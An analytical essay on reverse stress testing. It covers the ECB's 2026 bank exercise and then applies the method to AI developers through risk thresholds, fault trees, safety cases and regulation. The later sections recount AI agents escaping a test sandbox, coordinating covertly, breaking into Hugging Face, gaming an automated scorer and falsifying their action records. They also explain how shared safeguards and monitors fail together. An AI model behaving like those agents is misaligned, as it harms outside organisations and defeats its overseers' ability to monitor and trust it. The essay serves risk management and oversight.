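| True loss if GDP falls by 6% | 150 basis points | 450 basis points |

The two submissions are identical, so the ECB could not distinguish between the banks using the test alone. It would need other evidence, such as each bank's losses in an earlier recession, the losses of banks with similar borrowers, or the result of running both loan books through the same model. Past losses can also mislead if government support kept borrowers solvent at the time.

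A reverse test makes the problem easier to notice. In a forward test with a 6% fall in GDP, the second bank would report a loss of only 150 basis points, which might reassure its supervisor. In a reverse test, the bank has to report a scenario with a 12% fall in GDP, which may prompt the supervisor to ask why it would take such a severe recession to cause a moderate loss.

David Aikman, director of the National Institute of Economic and Social Research in London, had raised the same problem five months earlier in an essay for the Systemic Risk Centre (2026). In the Bank of England's 2021 forward test, global growth fell to about seven standard deviations below its average. The combined CET1 ratio of the major UK banks fell by five to six percentage points, but no major bank fell below the level the test required. Aikman thought poor models explained this result better than extraordinarily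 strong banks did. He noted that an estimate from share prices implied a capital shortfall of £50 billion to £60 billion at the time. He acknowledged that such estimates are imperfect. They also measure a different shock, so they cannot settle which explanation is right. He wanted supervisors to run more reverse tests because doing so forces supervisors to work out what would break the system.

The ECB found clearer signs of bad modelling at some banks. Their loan losses or interest income reacted unusually strongly or weakly to the economy, or moved in an unexpected direction, with loan losses falling in some cases. A supervisor can challenge such results without knowing how risky the bank is.

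### When many banks sell at once

The banks planned many of the same management actions. The ECB grouped these actions by how far they depend on conditions outside the bank.

| Dependence on outside conditions | Action | Share of banks |
|---|---|---|
| Depends on them directly | Sell portfolios or other assets | 40% |
| | Change interest rates on deposits or loans | 39% |
| | Raise capital | 22% |
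| The bank decides, but conditions affect the result | Suspend dividends or cut other payouts | 59% |
| | Reduce or stop new business | 50% |
| | Tighten lending standards | 47% |
| Largely independent of them | Strengthen IT and recovery from cyberattacks | 74% |
| | Improve monitoring and early warning | 60% |
| | Cut costs | 44% |

The banks that estimated the effect of their actions expected them to recover a material share of the lost capital. The ECB found most of the actions plausible for a single bank but was less sure they would work in a crisis affecting many banks. As Leung asked, "if everyone is selling down, who's buying?"

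In an example with ten copies of the invented bank, each has €4.5 billion of CET1 capital and €50 billion of risk-weighted assets after losing 300 basis points, and each plans to sell €5 billion of business loans. If one bank sells, buyers pay 98 cents per euro of loans, and each additional seller lowers the price by 2 cents.

| Banks selling | Price per euro of loans | Capital left (€ billion) | Risk-weighted assets (€ billion) | CET1 ratio of each seller |
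|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4.5 | 50 | 9.0% |
| 1 | 98 cents | 4.4 | 45 | 9.8% |
| 4 | 92 cents | 4.1 | 45 | 9.1% |
| 7 | 86 cents | 3.8 | 45 | 8.4% |
| 10 | 80 cents | 3.5 | 45 | 7.8% |

All ten plans project a ratio of 9.8%, and each is correct if the other nine banks do nothing. If four of the ten banks sell, the same 40% share as in the ECB's results, selling barely helps them. If all ten sell, each ends up well below the 9% it would have had by keeping its loans.

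The turning point follows from the definition of the ratio. Write *C* for the bank's capital, *R* for its risk-weighted assets, *w* for the risk weight of the loans it sells, *A* for their amount and *d* for the discount. The sale raises the ratio only if:

(*C* − *dA*) / (*R* − *wA*) > *C* / *R*, which simplifies to *d* < *w* × *C* / *R*

For business loans, which have a weight of 100%, the discount must be smaller than the bank's current ratio of 9%. For mortgages with a weight of 30%, it must be below 2.7%. If mortgage prices fell in the same way as in the example, a second seller would be enough to make the sale harmful. A bank in trouble can accept only a smaller discount than a healthy one, because its ratio is lower.

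Other actions can also backfire. If half of all banks reduce new lending, companies that need to renew their loans may default, including customers of the banks that kept lending. Cutting dividends saves cash whatever other banks do, but the ECB warned that some banks had not considered how investors would react. SVB's depositors rushed to withdraw their money after the bank announced a plan to strengthen its finances.

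The ECB had all the banks' plans, while each bank could see only its own. By publishing the share of banks that planned each action, the ECB gave each bank a reason to revise its own assumptions. A bank that knows 40% of its peers also plan to sell could assume a lower price, or agree a sale before a crisis. Publishing these figures was a small step towards the repeated rounds of testing that Haldane proposed in 2009.

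### Liquidity and growth under stress

The scenarios reduced banks' liquidity much less than their capital. The median LCR fell from 186% to 163% over the year, far above the 100% minimum. Some banks' foreign-currency LCRs fell below 100%, but other banks projected little or no change.

These falls are small compared with a real run. The invented bank's LCR would drop from 188% to 163% if households withdrew about €2.3 billion of their less stable deposits, under 3% of the bank's total deposits, and the bank did not replace them. Credit Suisse, with a similar starting ratio, lost about a quarter of its deposits in a month.

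The ECB concluded that many banks did not properly capture how capital and liquidity problems feed each other. A scenario that leaves out this link will be too mild, because it omits the cost of replacing deposits and of selling assets quickly. Credit Suisse's depositors ran even though the bank still had plenty of capital, which a bank could reasonably have thought would prevent a run.

The ECB also thought some banks were too optimistic about growth. In general, they expected their balance sheets to grow much more slowly than in normal times, but not to shrink. New lending brings in interest income that offsets losses, but in a recession there may be few good borrowers. A bank that lists stopping new business among its management actions cannot also count on the income from that business.

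Some scenarios had little connection to the bank's largest or most vulnerable loan portfolios, and the ECB called some banks' methods "rather rudimentary". One possible reason, based on KPMG's experience with banks, is that large banks often employ economists who understand geopolitical risk but are not always in close contact with the staff who plan for it, while smaller banks may have no such economists.

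### The industry's response

The Luxembourg bankers' association (ABBL) emphasised in *ECB reverse stress test puts geopolitical risk into focus* (2026) that banks had generally produced meaningful scenarios, and it described the weaknesses as areas for refinement. This favourable view matches the ECB's overall verdict, but it understates the problem with plans that may depend on buyers who would not be there.

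Van Wiggen was more concerned that the averages hide differences between banks. The ECB published no results for individual banks, so investors cannot tell which ones needed only a mild shock or assumed unrealistic sales. He advised investors to read banks' later disclosures closely, especially if a bank's Pillar 2 requirement rises.

Grünbichler (2026) argued in *The ECB's geopolitical stress test needs a price* that only a market could establish what insurance against geopolitical losses should cost, and that no such market exists. The lack of a market price matters to a board deciding how much to spend on protection. Still, a bank can often compare the costs of particular measures, such as lending less to one industry or holding more cash, without knowing the price of insuring against every geopolitical event.

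Leung also asked why 60% of banks listed better monitoring and early warning among the actions they would take in a crisis, when they should have both in place before one starts.

### From the test to the banks' decisions

The exercise is better evidence of banks' skill at reverse testing than earlier reviews were, because one supervisor examined 110 tests with the same target. Most banks could write a coherent geopolitical scenario and translate it into a loss of capital. Many were worse at linking that loss to liquidity, and some made poor assumptions about how they could respond. The banks knew the ECB would read their work, so the findings may overstate the care they take in an ordinary year.

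These findings do not show whether the test changed what banks do. A bank could describe in detail how an energy shock would ruin its industrial borrowers and still lend to them on the same terms. To find out, the ECB would have to compare banks' lending limits, prices, funding and contingency plans before and after the test. A list of management actions is also no proof that managers would take them in time, as Credit Suisse's attempt to use its recovery plan showed.

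Banks' treatment of climate and nature risks offers some evidence that they do not always act on risks they have identified. According to Bentzien, in *EZB/Elderson*, Frank Elderson, a member of the ECB's executive board, said in October 2026 that only 15% of banks' ICAAPs covered all the risks that the banks themselves considered material.

On 19 November the ECB published the results of its annual review of banks. It had imposed new qualitative measures on 78 banks, requiring them to correct weaknesses. Becker reports that 24% of the measures concerned governance, including how well boards work, and that the total was about half the previous year's. These figures cover the whole review, so they do not show how many measures resulted from the reverse test. The ECB was also simplifying its review to concentrate on the most serious problems, so the fall in the number of measures does not show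 that banks improved.

Buch repeated two of the test's criticisms when she presented the review, according to Europa Press' *El BCE alerta de que el golpe geopolítico tardará en aflorar* (2026). Some banks underestimated the links between solvency and liquidity, and they might be unable to raise capital in a crisis if many banks tried at once. The ECB had also found deficiencies in cybersecurity, the management of outside suppliers and IT controls at 92% of the banks it supervises. In the reverse test, 74% of banks had listed IT resilience or recovery from cyberattacks among their actions. If the two figures describe the same group of banks, at least 66% were relying on an area where the ECB had found weaknesses.

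Defaults from the Gulf war may soon provide a check on the banks' loss estimates. On 1 December Buch told the European Parliament that companies' risk of default may peak about a year after a disruption to oil supplies, according to newmoney's *Stress tests 2027* (2026). If so, these defaults may not peak until early 2027.

The next EU-wide forward test starts in late January 2027, with results due at the end of July. It applies the same scenarios to every bank and limits some of the banks' own assumptions, so it could help the ECB distinguish safe banks from those whose models are insensitive to stress. If a bank needed an extraordinary recession to lose 300 basis points in the 2026 test but loses far more than similar banks in the 2027 test, its supervisor should examine its model closely.

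## How AI developers and regulators reason backward from harm

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, often begin a safety assessment with a harm and work back to its possible causes. A bank's reverse stress test starts from the bank's own failure, but an AI developer could cause a catastrophe and stay in business, so its assessments start from harm to other people, such as a pandemic that somebody caused with a model's help.

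### From a harm to a capability threshold

A threat model describes one way an AI model could cause harm. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has a voluntary set of rules called the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The policy, now in version 3.4, covers four kinds of threat. Anthropic published the first version in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

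One of the four threats is a new chemical or biological weapon that does at least as much harm as the Covid pandemic. Anthropic then considers what prevents such an attack today and points to a shortage of experts, since perhaps only hundreds of people could do the most difficult work. It concludes that a model becomes dangerous once it could replace one of those experts on a well-funded team. A level of ability that calls for stronger protections, like this one, is called a capability threshold.

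How well the threshold works depends on whether its assumption about what holds attackers back is correct. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the newsletter writer thezvi thought it reasonable to treat scarce expertise as the main scenario but worried about considering no others.

Developers also need a rule for choosing which harms to start from. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives five criteria: a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Three categories met these criteria: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI left others for further research, including long-range autonomy and the undermining of safeguards.

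Requiring that a risk be measurable is practical, because a threshold is useless without a test, but it can exclude a danger that nobody has learned to test for. Fifteen months later, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. Cybersecurity was already a tracked category, but the agents also got past the controls around them.

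As one of its criteria, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives lower priority to attacks that have been rare or less damaging in the past, unless the company has specific reasons to expect AI to change the pattern. Without that exception, the criterion would build disaster myopia into the method.

Even a well-chosen threshold can be hard to apply. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is met if its models could replace all its research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI doubles the rate of progress, so that two years' gains arrive in one. If computing power and algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, the combined gain is ninefold, and doubled progress would be an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the threshold would not be met if progress were steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI.

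Anthropic (2026) had acknowledged in February that it was increasingly hard to show that its models had not crossed an earlier version of this threshold. A company that redefines a threshold as its models approach it can avoid a breach, much as SVB's managers removed one by changing an assumption. Anthropic publishes each change with its reasons. But thezvi expects any leading developer to change a threshold once a model that seems harmless has crossed it, and wants companies to honour thresholds even then.

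### A small fault tree

A threshold marks the point at which a model is capable of harm, but it doesn't show how the harm would get past the developer's safeguards. Engineers work that out with fault trees, which put the unwanted event at the top and connect it to its causes through two kinds of gate. An AND gate requires all the causes below it, and an OR gate requires only one.

In a hypothetical example, a developer tests AI agents in a sandbox, a computing environment cut off from the outside world. The top event is that an agent damages a stranger's computer. This can happen only if the agent attempts something harmful, the sandbox fails, and nobody stops the agent in time. The last condition has two possible causes, joined by an OR gate, so either one is enough.

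| Cause | Probability in a year |
|---|---|
| The agent attempts something harmful | 10% |
| The sandbox fails | 5% |
| The monitoring software misses the attempt | 10% |
| Staff react too late | 5% |

If the causes are independent, the chance that nobody stops the agent is 1 − (0.90 × 0.95) = 14.5%. The chance of the top event is:

0.10 × 0.05 × 0.145 ≈ 0.0007, or about 1 in 1,400

Now suppose there is also a 1% chance that an employee sets up a test wrongly, which opens the sandbox to the internet and turns off the monitoring. The chance of the top event rises to about 1 in 580. The tree then has three routes to the top, each of which is a breaking scenario:

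| Route | Probability |
|---|---|
| Harmful attempt, wrongly set-up test | 1 in 1,000 |
| Harmful attempt, sandbox failure, missed by monitoring | 1 in 2,000 |
| Harmful attempt, sandbox failure, slow staff | 1 in 4,000 |

The first version of the tree left out the most likely route to harm, which disables two safeguards at once. The danger is real. According to thezvi, Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times in one evaluation before reviewers later noticed.

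Fault trees work best for parts that fail independently, such as valves. But an agent might notice that the sandbox is open and respond to it. If that raised its chance of a harmful attempt from 10% to 80%, the first route would have a probability of 1 in 125. Multiplying separate failure rates can therefore greatly understate the risk from a capable agent.

### Eight pathways and the risks outside them

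Anthropic's second Risk Report, published in August 2026, has a similar structure. It concerns misalignment, which roughly means that a model acts on aims its developer would reject. As *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains, Anthropic identifies eight pathways to catastrophe, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors or copying itself to outside computers. It then divides the risk into three kinds: misalignment it already knows about, unknown misalignment that appears across many situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in some. For each kind, the calculation is:

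risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

Adding the three kinds works like an OR gate, and multiplying the factors like an AND gate. But Anthropic mostly argues that a factor is low without giving a number.

Many of the arguments depend on the claim that models are unlikely to be able to act against their developer without leaving evidence. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has dangerous aims, and testing would reveal such aims 90% of the time. If testing finds nothing, the chance falls to 1.1%. If the model is good at hiding its aims and testing would reveal them only 20% of the time, the chance falls only to 8.2%. A clean result is therefore strong evidence only if the model is unlikely to be able to hide its aims.

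Anthropic also has to argue that the eight pathways are enough. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* interprets its case as essentially that it tried its best to think of others. thezvi objects that ruling out eight listed dangers is little evidence against an unlisted one, because the company designed its defences with the list in mind. The eight would be a fairer sample if the people who built the defences had not seen the list. The invented building society had the same problem with causes missing from its model, and a longer list would reduce the problem but not remove it.

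### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers use safety cases to explain why a model is safe enough to develop or deploy.

The writer starts with an outcome to rule out, such as sabotage by a model, and the top claim is that it will not happen. Smaller claims support the top claim, for instance that the model cannot carry out sabotage unnoticed and that monitoring would catch an attempt, and evidence supports each smaller claim. A reader can then challenge the argument at its weakest point.

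METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, did this with Anthropic's February report. It found that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. In a separate review of Anthropic's report on sabotage, METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible" but considered several subclaims weak. It was confident partly because the model had been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That is limited evidence about a rare disaster, as were the ten calm years before the financial crisis.

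The evidence in a safety case can also be wrong about the company itself. In February, Anthropic rated the risk that its models would help small groups obtain known chemical or biological weapons as very low but not negligible. The protections it listed included filters that block dangerous conversations. But from May 2025 to April 2026 those filters did not run on the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which drew on the August report. About 50,000 people had access, and many of the vendors that vetted them lacked adequate screening.

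A case that starts by claiming that a system is safe can encourage its writers to look for evidence that supports the claim. In a reverse stress test, staff must explain how the harm happened despite the filters, so they have more reason to check where filters are missing. Anthropic's policy partly adopts this approach by committing the company to investigate "the case for risk".

OpenAI took up safety cases after the Hugging Face incident. Its September 2026 post *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* covers reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, but not deployment. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* quotes OpenAI calling safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceding that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI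 risk* (2026) described safety cases as a process the company had introduced. It also required a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and then to public release.

### Who decides, and what depends on the result

| | Who chooses the harms | Who sees the result | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Risk Reports | Anthropic | Chief executive, board, at least 200 staff; the public, with redactions | Whether to continue developing and deploying models |
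| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | OpenAI, by its five criteria | An internal advisory group, company leaders and a board committee | Which safeguards a model needs before release or, at the higher threshold, during development |
| OpenAI's safety cases for training | OpenAI | OpenAI's staff; the advisory group and board committee may review decisions | Whether and how training proceeds |

In each case the developer chooses the harms, as an insurer does in its ORSA. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer approve each Risk Report. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the company's directors, must also approve it if the decision relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway. The policy requires an outside review only if a model has crossed the threshold for automated research and the public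 version omits important information. The Trust can request a review at other times, but thezvi notes that it did not request one for the August report.

Bad results now constrain Anthropic's decisions less than they once did. Its earlier policy committed it to adequate safeguards regardless of what competitors did. Under version 3, it promises to delay a highly capable model mainly when it has a clear lead or when its competitors have strong safety measures that it has not yet matched. Anthropic argues that if one careful company paused alone, the least careful would set the pace of development. GovAI thought it better on balance to be honest about this than to keep promises that the company would not follow.

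The use test is whether an assessment affects real decisions, and there is some evidence that OpenAI's threshold does. In August 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on models intended for release for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. It also extended its monitoring, which requires an estimated 20% more computing power for the activity it covers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). However, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the changes both to early evidence that its Astra model might cross the higher cyber threshold and to the Hugging Face incident. It is hard to tell how much the company would have done because of the threshold alone.

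### What the laws require

Developers can voluntarily sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI as a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories write scenarios for each systemic risk and send a report on each model to the AI Office. The code specifies four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks.

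California's law requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers must also summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. Illinois will require independent audits from 2028.

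| Rule | Does it demand the developer's own view? | Does it have a use test? |
|---|---|---|
| EU code | Yes, in addition to the four specified risks | Yes: signatories proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable |
| California and New York | Partly: the developer writes the framework, but the law defines the harms | A weak one: the developer must follow its own framework |
| Illinois audits | They add an outsider's view | Only if auditors examine how the developer made its decisions |

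The EU code has the strongest use test as written, but a developer can pass it by judging its own risks acceptable. A regulator would need to see whether a report ever led the developer to delay a release or change a safeguard, just as an insurance supervisor needs board minutes. A developer could also pass an audit of its procedures even if its reasoning is unsound. Anthropic, for example, plans a yearly outside review of whether it followed its own procedures, which it keeps separate from any review of whether its reasoning is sound.

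Developers may also write one document for the regulator and use another to make decisions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how its practices meet the Californian and European rules. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also handles legal definitions in separate documents. Having separate documents need not be a bad sign if the internal standard is stricter, but a regulator who reads only the legal document cannot apply a use test to the internal one.

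### Proposals to borrow from finance

*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2023) proposes that AI developers adopt a risk management structure common in banks, in which product teams manage the risks of what they build, a separate risk function challenges them, and internal auditors check both. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) reviews techniques from other safety-critical industries and recommends ten, including scenario analysis and the bow-tie method, which traces a harmful event back to its causes and forward to its consequences. The ten do not include reverse stress tests or the ORSA, and no frontier developer appears to have published either.

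Anthropic's Risk Reports come closest to an insurer's own risk and solvency assessment (ORSA). Anthropic describes the first report as an assessment of its activities as a whole, and the company must produce a new report every three to six months. But the reports cover only a few catastrophic harms, whereas an insurer has to consider every material risk to its solvency. The August report left cyberattacks out of its main threat models, which thezvi found odd.

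## What a reverse stress test of an AI developer would need

An AI developer could run a reverse stress test by following the steps the FSA gave British firms. It would define failure, list the ways it could happen, discard those existing safeguards would stop, rank the rest, act on them and have the board approve the result. In the example below, AI agents being tested act on outside computers without permission, and the developer does not notice for days. This happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts models and data for other developers.

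### Defining the failure

Suppose an AI developer's board starts by defining failure as an incident in which agents under test act on another organisation's computers without permission and nobody at the developer notices for three days.

The developer's board should count the time until somebody stops the agents, rather than the time until somebody notices a warning, because staff may notice a warning and let the agents continue. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI's staff failed for weeks to notice that their models were swapping notes on a hidden message board. But OpenAI wrote in its technical report of 26 August that one team had seen the message board and forbidden internet access around 26 May. On 27 June, other staff followed up an alert, traced it to a cybersecurity test and advised that there was no need to stop the test.

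The three-day limit is also too long, because once the agents could run commands on one of Hugging Face's computers, they needed less than 13 hours to gain administrator-level access to several groups of them. A developer that stopped its agents after two days would not meet this definition of failure, even though most of the harm would already be done. The invented board therefore shortens the limit to 12 hours.

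### From routes to actions

Staff from research, security and operations then list ways in which this could happen, and check each one against the safeguards the company has.

| Route | Existing safeguard | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agents connect directly to the internet | A network block | Stopped |
| Agents trick an employee into giving them access | A second employee must approve | Stopped |
| An employee opens a test to the internet by mistake | A written checklist | Not stopped |
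| Agents take over a service that many tests share and reach the internet through it | The service's own access controls | Not stopped |
| Agents get out by any path, and staff mistake the warning for a technical fault | The judgement of whoever is on call | Not stopped |

Staff can easily discard too many routes at this step if they count safeguards that the company owns but does not use during tests. OpenAI had turned off some protections in its cybersecurity tests to measure what the models could do without them. It later ran an automated reviewer from its public products on records of the attack, and the reviewer flagged most of the dangerous actions. A planner who assumed that this reviewer was running during the tests would have discarded the route that the agents took.

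The board ranks the three remaining routes by how likely each would be to explain an escape if agents had got out. It might put the shared service first because every test depends on it, then the misread warning, then the mistaken set-up. The board could isolate the service, check every set-up automatically and require staff to stop a test if they cannot explain a warning within 30 minutes. The 30-minute rule is cheap and would limit the damage from all three routes, so the board might adopt it first.

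Finally, the board approves the ranking and the actions, and records any route it has decided to accept. This record matters because directors may already know about a weakness. Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* recounts a Reuters report in which five people said that employees' security concerns, including poor checks on some software tools, had reached OpenAI's executives and board. OpenAI says it regularly checks the security of its internal tools. An outsider could see from a signed test what the directors had decided to do about such concerns.

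### Checking the exercise against the July attack

OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face after two months of smaller incidents.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Left notes for one another on a shared service | |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through that service | One team saw forbidden internet access around this time |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the service | Staff followed up an alert and let the test run |
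| 4–6 July | Overloaded the service until it went down | Staff found the takeover, rebuilt the service and blocked the known paths |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again by another path | Had restarted cybersecurity tests the day before |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | |
| 19–20 July | Broke into more of OpenAI's own systems | Staff followed up an alert, found the link to Hugging Face and stopped the tests |

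On 26 May, agents had also used other people's exposed login credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face. OpenAI found no connection between this and the July attack, but the agents had already acted on an outside system without authorisation.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. The three investigators work for METR and Redwood Research, two independent organisations, and spent six days at OpenAI.

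| Link in the chain | Could a test before July have named it? |
|---|---|
| Agents cheat when they cannot do a task | Yes, OpenAI had studied such behaviour for a decade |
| A shared service leads to the internet | Yes, agents had used it in May |
| Agents find a flaw that nobody knew about | Yes as a general risk, since the tests measured this skill, but not the particular flaw |
| Staff see a warning and let the test run | Yes, this happened on 27 June |
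| Agents in separate tests exchange notes | Yes, after May |
| Hundreds of agents divide up the work of an attack | Probably not |
| Agents risk failing their own tasks to help the others | Probably not |
| Agents falsify the records of their actions | Only in a simple form |

Many of the tasks were impossible, which gave the agents a reason to cheat. No model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, yet these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. Staff could have asked in advance what a very persistent agent would do with a task it could not complete.

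One investigator's account suggests that some links were hard to foresee. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), she lists five things she had got wrong when she began work: the scale of the attack, the amount of messaging, the agents' goals, their willingness to help one another and their efforts to manipulate records. For example, she had assumed that the agents wanted the answers to their tasks, but they had worked out how to produce those and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the automated scorer. Cotra studies such risks for a living and already knew that an attack had happened, so a planning group in June would probably have missed these things too.

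However, the general outcome was foreseeable. METR had concluded in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, to which OpenAI contributed, that agents inside AI companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", meaning groups of agents that run without human knowledge or permission.

The developer also did not need to foresee every link. If staff had stopped the tests on 27 June and removed the shared service, the agents could not have used it to organise the July attack, whatever their goals. Blocking the known paths was not enough, because agents reached the internet again through the rebuilt service less than 47 hours after OpenAI brought it online on 6 July. A board that ranked the shared service first would have needed to treat any such service as a possible way out, even after staff had fixed every known flaw.

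The account of the missed warnings comes mostly from OpenAI, because the independent investigation did not cover the company's safeguards or its response. The account is fairly credible because the facts embarrass the company. The investigators delegated much of their analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, and could not rule out that it had misled them.

CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (2026) reported that agents running on OpenAI and Anthropic models took unauthorised actions during security tests.

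### What carries over from banks

The mathematics of the design point does not apply directly, because there is no agreed reference distribution for the behaviour of AI agents. A bank can estimate how often house prices and business failures have moved together, but a developer has only a short record of incidents from models it has since replaced, and training can change how often a model misbehaves. OpenAI found that attempts to probe forbidden parts of the environment became more common during one of the training runs that led to the model behind most of the attack.

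The board can still rank routes without probabilities, as the FSA allowed, but it also needs a rule for when to act. It could act on any route whose steps have all happened somewhere, even if never together. By 5 July, OpenAI's agents had reached the internet through the shared service, taken control of that service and used other people's credentials on an outside site. Staff had also seen a warning and let a test continue. The rule would have required OpenAI to act, although it may have learned some of these facts only in its later investigation.

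A developer also has no capital ratio to show how close it is to failure. The nearest equivalent may be the difference between how long agents need to do serious harm and how long staff need to stop them. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding worrying activity, and expects them to pause that activity if they cannot rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. If agents need 13 hours to do serious harm, this would leave a margin of 12 hours. But the next model may work faster, and staff may be slower than planned. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, California alleges that OpenAI detected another escape within minutes on 20 September, but that the training run continued for two more hours.

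Safeguards can fail together, much as banks' plans to sell assets fail when all of them sell at once. Suppose a developer has three safeguards, each of which fails in 1 attempt out of 10. If they are independent, all three fail in 1 attempt out of 1,000. Now suppose that all three rely on one service, and that agents take over this service in 1 attempt out of 50. The chance that everything fails becomes:

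0.02 + (0.98 × 0.001) ≈ 0.021, or about 1 in 48

Adding a fourth safeguard that relies on the same service improves this only to 1 in 50. Moving one of the original three off the service improves it to about 1 in 336. OpenAI drew a similar lesson from the attack and now wants its controls to be independent. A reverse test can help if staff ask, for each safeguard, what else would have to fail with it.

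An AI system may behave differently because it is being tested, unlike a bank's loans. OpenAI's agents expected the scorer to read the records of their actions. At least 20% of the agents in the investigators' data showed clear interest in tampering with these records, and about 7% made the record show a different command from the one they had run. The investigators found only small trials of this method, aimed at the automated scorer. But the same records were the investigators' main evidence, so a developer should list false records among its routes to failure.

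Behaviour also depends on the setting. When OpenAI reran the tests with the instructions and software from its public ChatGPT product, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. A developer that observed its models only in that setting would have seen little sign of the danger. A developer should therefore choose the settings for its reverse stress test from those in which the model runs, including internal tests with fewer safeguards.

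### The cost of writing it down

A developer that writes down how it could fail creates evidence that others can use against it. On 16 November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. According to IBTimes UK, the state alleges in its complaint that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents but had told investigators about more than 80. No court has tested the allegations, and Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI denies systematically neglecting safety. The state also argues that the company knew of the danger. This would have been much easier to prove if OpenAI had written a document in June that ranked the shared service as the most likely route to an attack.

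Suppose an incident would cost the invented developer $100 million, and that it has a 10% chance of happening each year. If the company has described the danger in writing, a court treats it more harshly and the cost rises to $300 million. Leaving aside the cost of the repairs, the expected losses are:

| What the developer does | Chance of an incident | Cost of an incident | Expected yearly loss |
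|---|---|---|---|
| Does not run the test | 10% | $100 million | $10 million |
| Runs it and fixes the problem | 2% | $300 million | $6 million |
| Runs it and does nothing | 10% | $300 million | $30 million |

The test benefits this company only if repairs reduce the chance of an incident below 3.3%. A manager who doubts that the board will pay for repairs has a reason to avoid the test. The table excludes harm to outsiders, so the company may also skip a test that would be worthwhile once that harm is counted. A court might instead be more lenient towards a company that looked for dangers and acted on them, which would make the test more attractive.

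Regulators and courts might read the test, but it could also leak to others. Rivals could use it to win customers, and attackers could use it to find the company's weak points.

### Confidentiality, outsiders and a duty to act

A developer could submit its test to a regulator in confidence, as British firms do with their reverse tests and American insurers do with their ORSA reports. This would keep the test from rivals and attackers, but courts might still obtain it unless a law protected it. Confidentiality alone does not ensure candour, since an insurer can still fear that its supervisor will respond to an honest ORSA by demanding more capital.

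The regulator would also have to make good use of the tests. The ECB compared banks' plans in its 2026 exercise and found that many relied on the same actions. An AI regulator could similarly check whether several developers depend on the same outside product or kind of safeguard and, if they do, publish a warning that names no company.

Outside evaluators can find things that staff miss, but only if they have enough time and access. OpenAI first planned for Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt to stay two days, then invited them back twice and gave them more data. They found that the agents had tried to falsify records on the fifth of their six days, so they would probably have missed this under the original plan.

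They also depended on OpenAI's goodwill. OpenAI chose the period they could examine and could remove non-public information from what they published. They agreed on seven questions with OpenAI. Six closely matched questions that METR had already published, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits. They stood by their conclusions but acknowledged that wanting to keep companies willing to share non-public information had affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. In its earlier study of four developers, METR had let any company withdraw without public notice, and had sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to its assessment.

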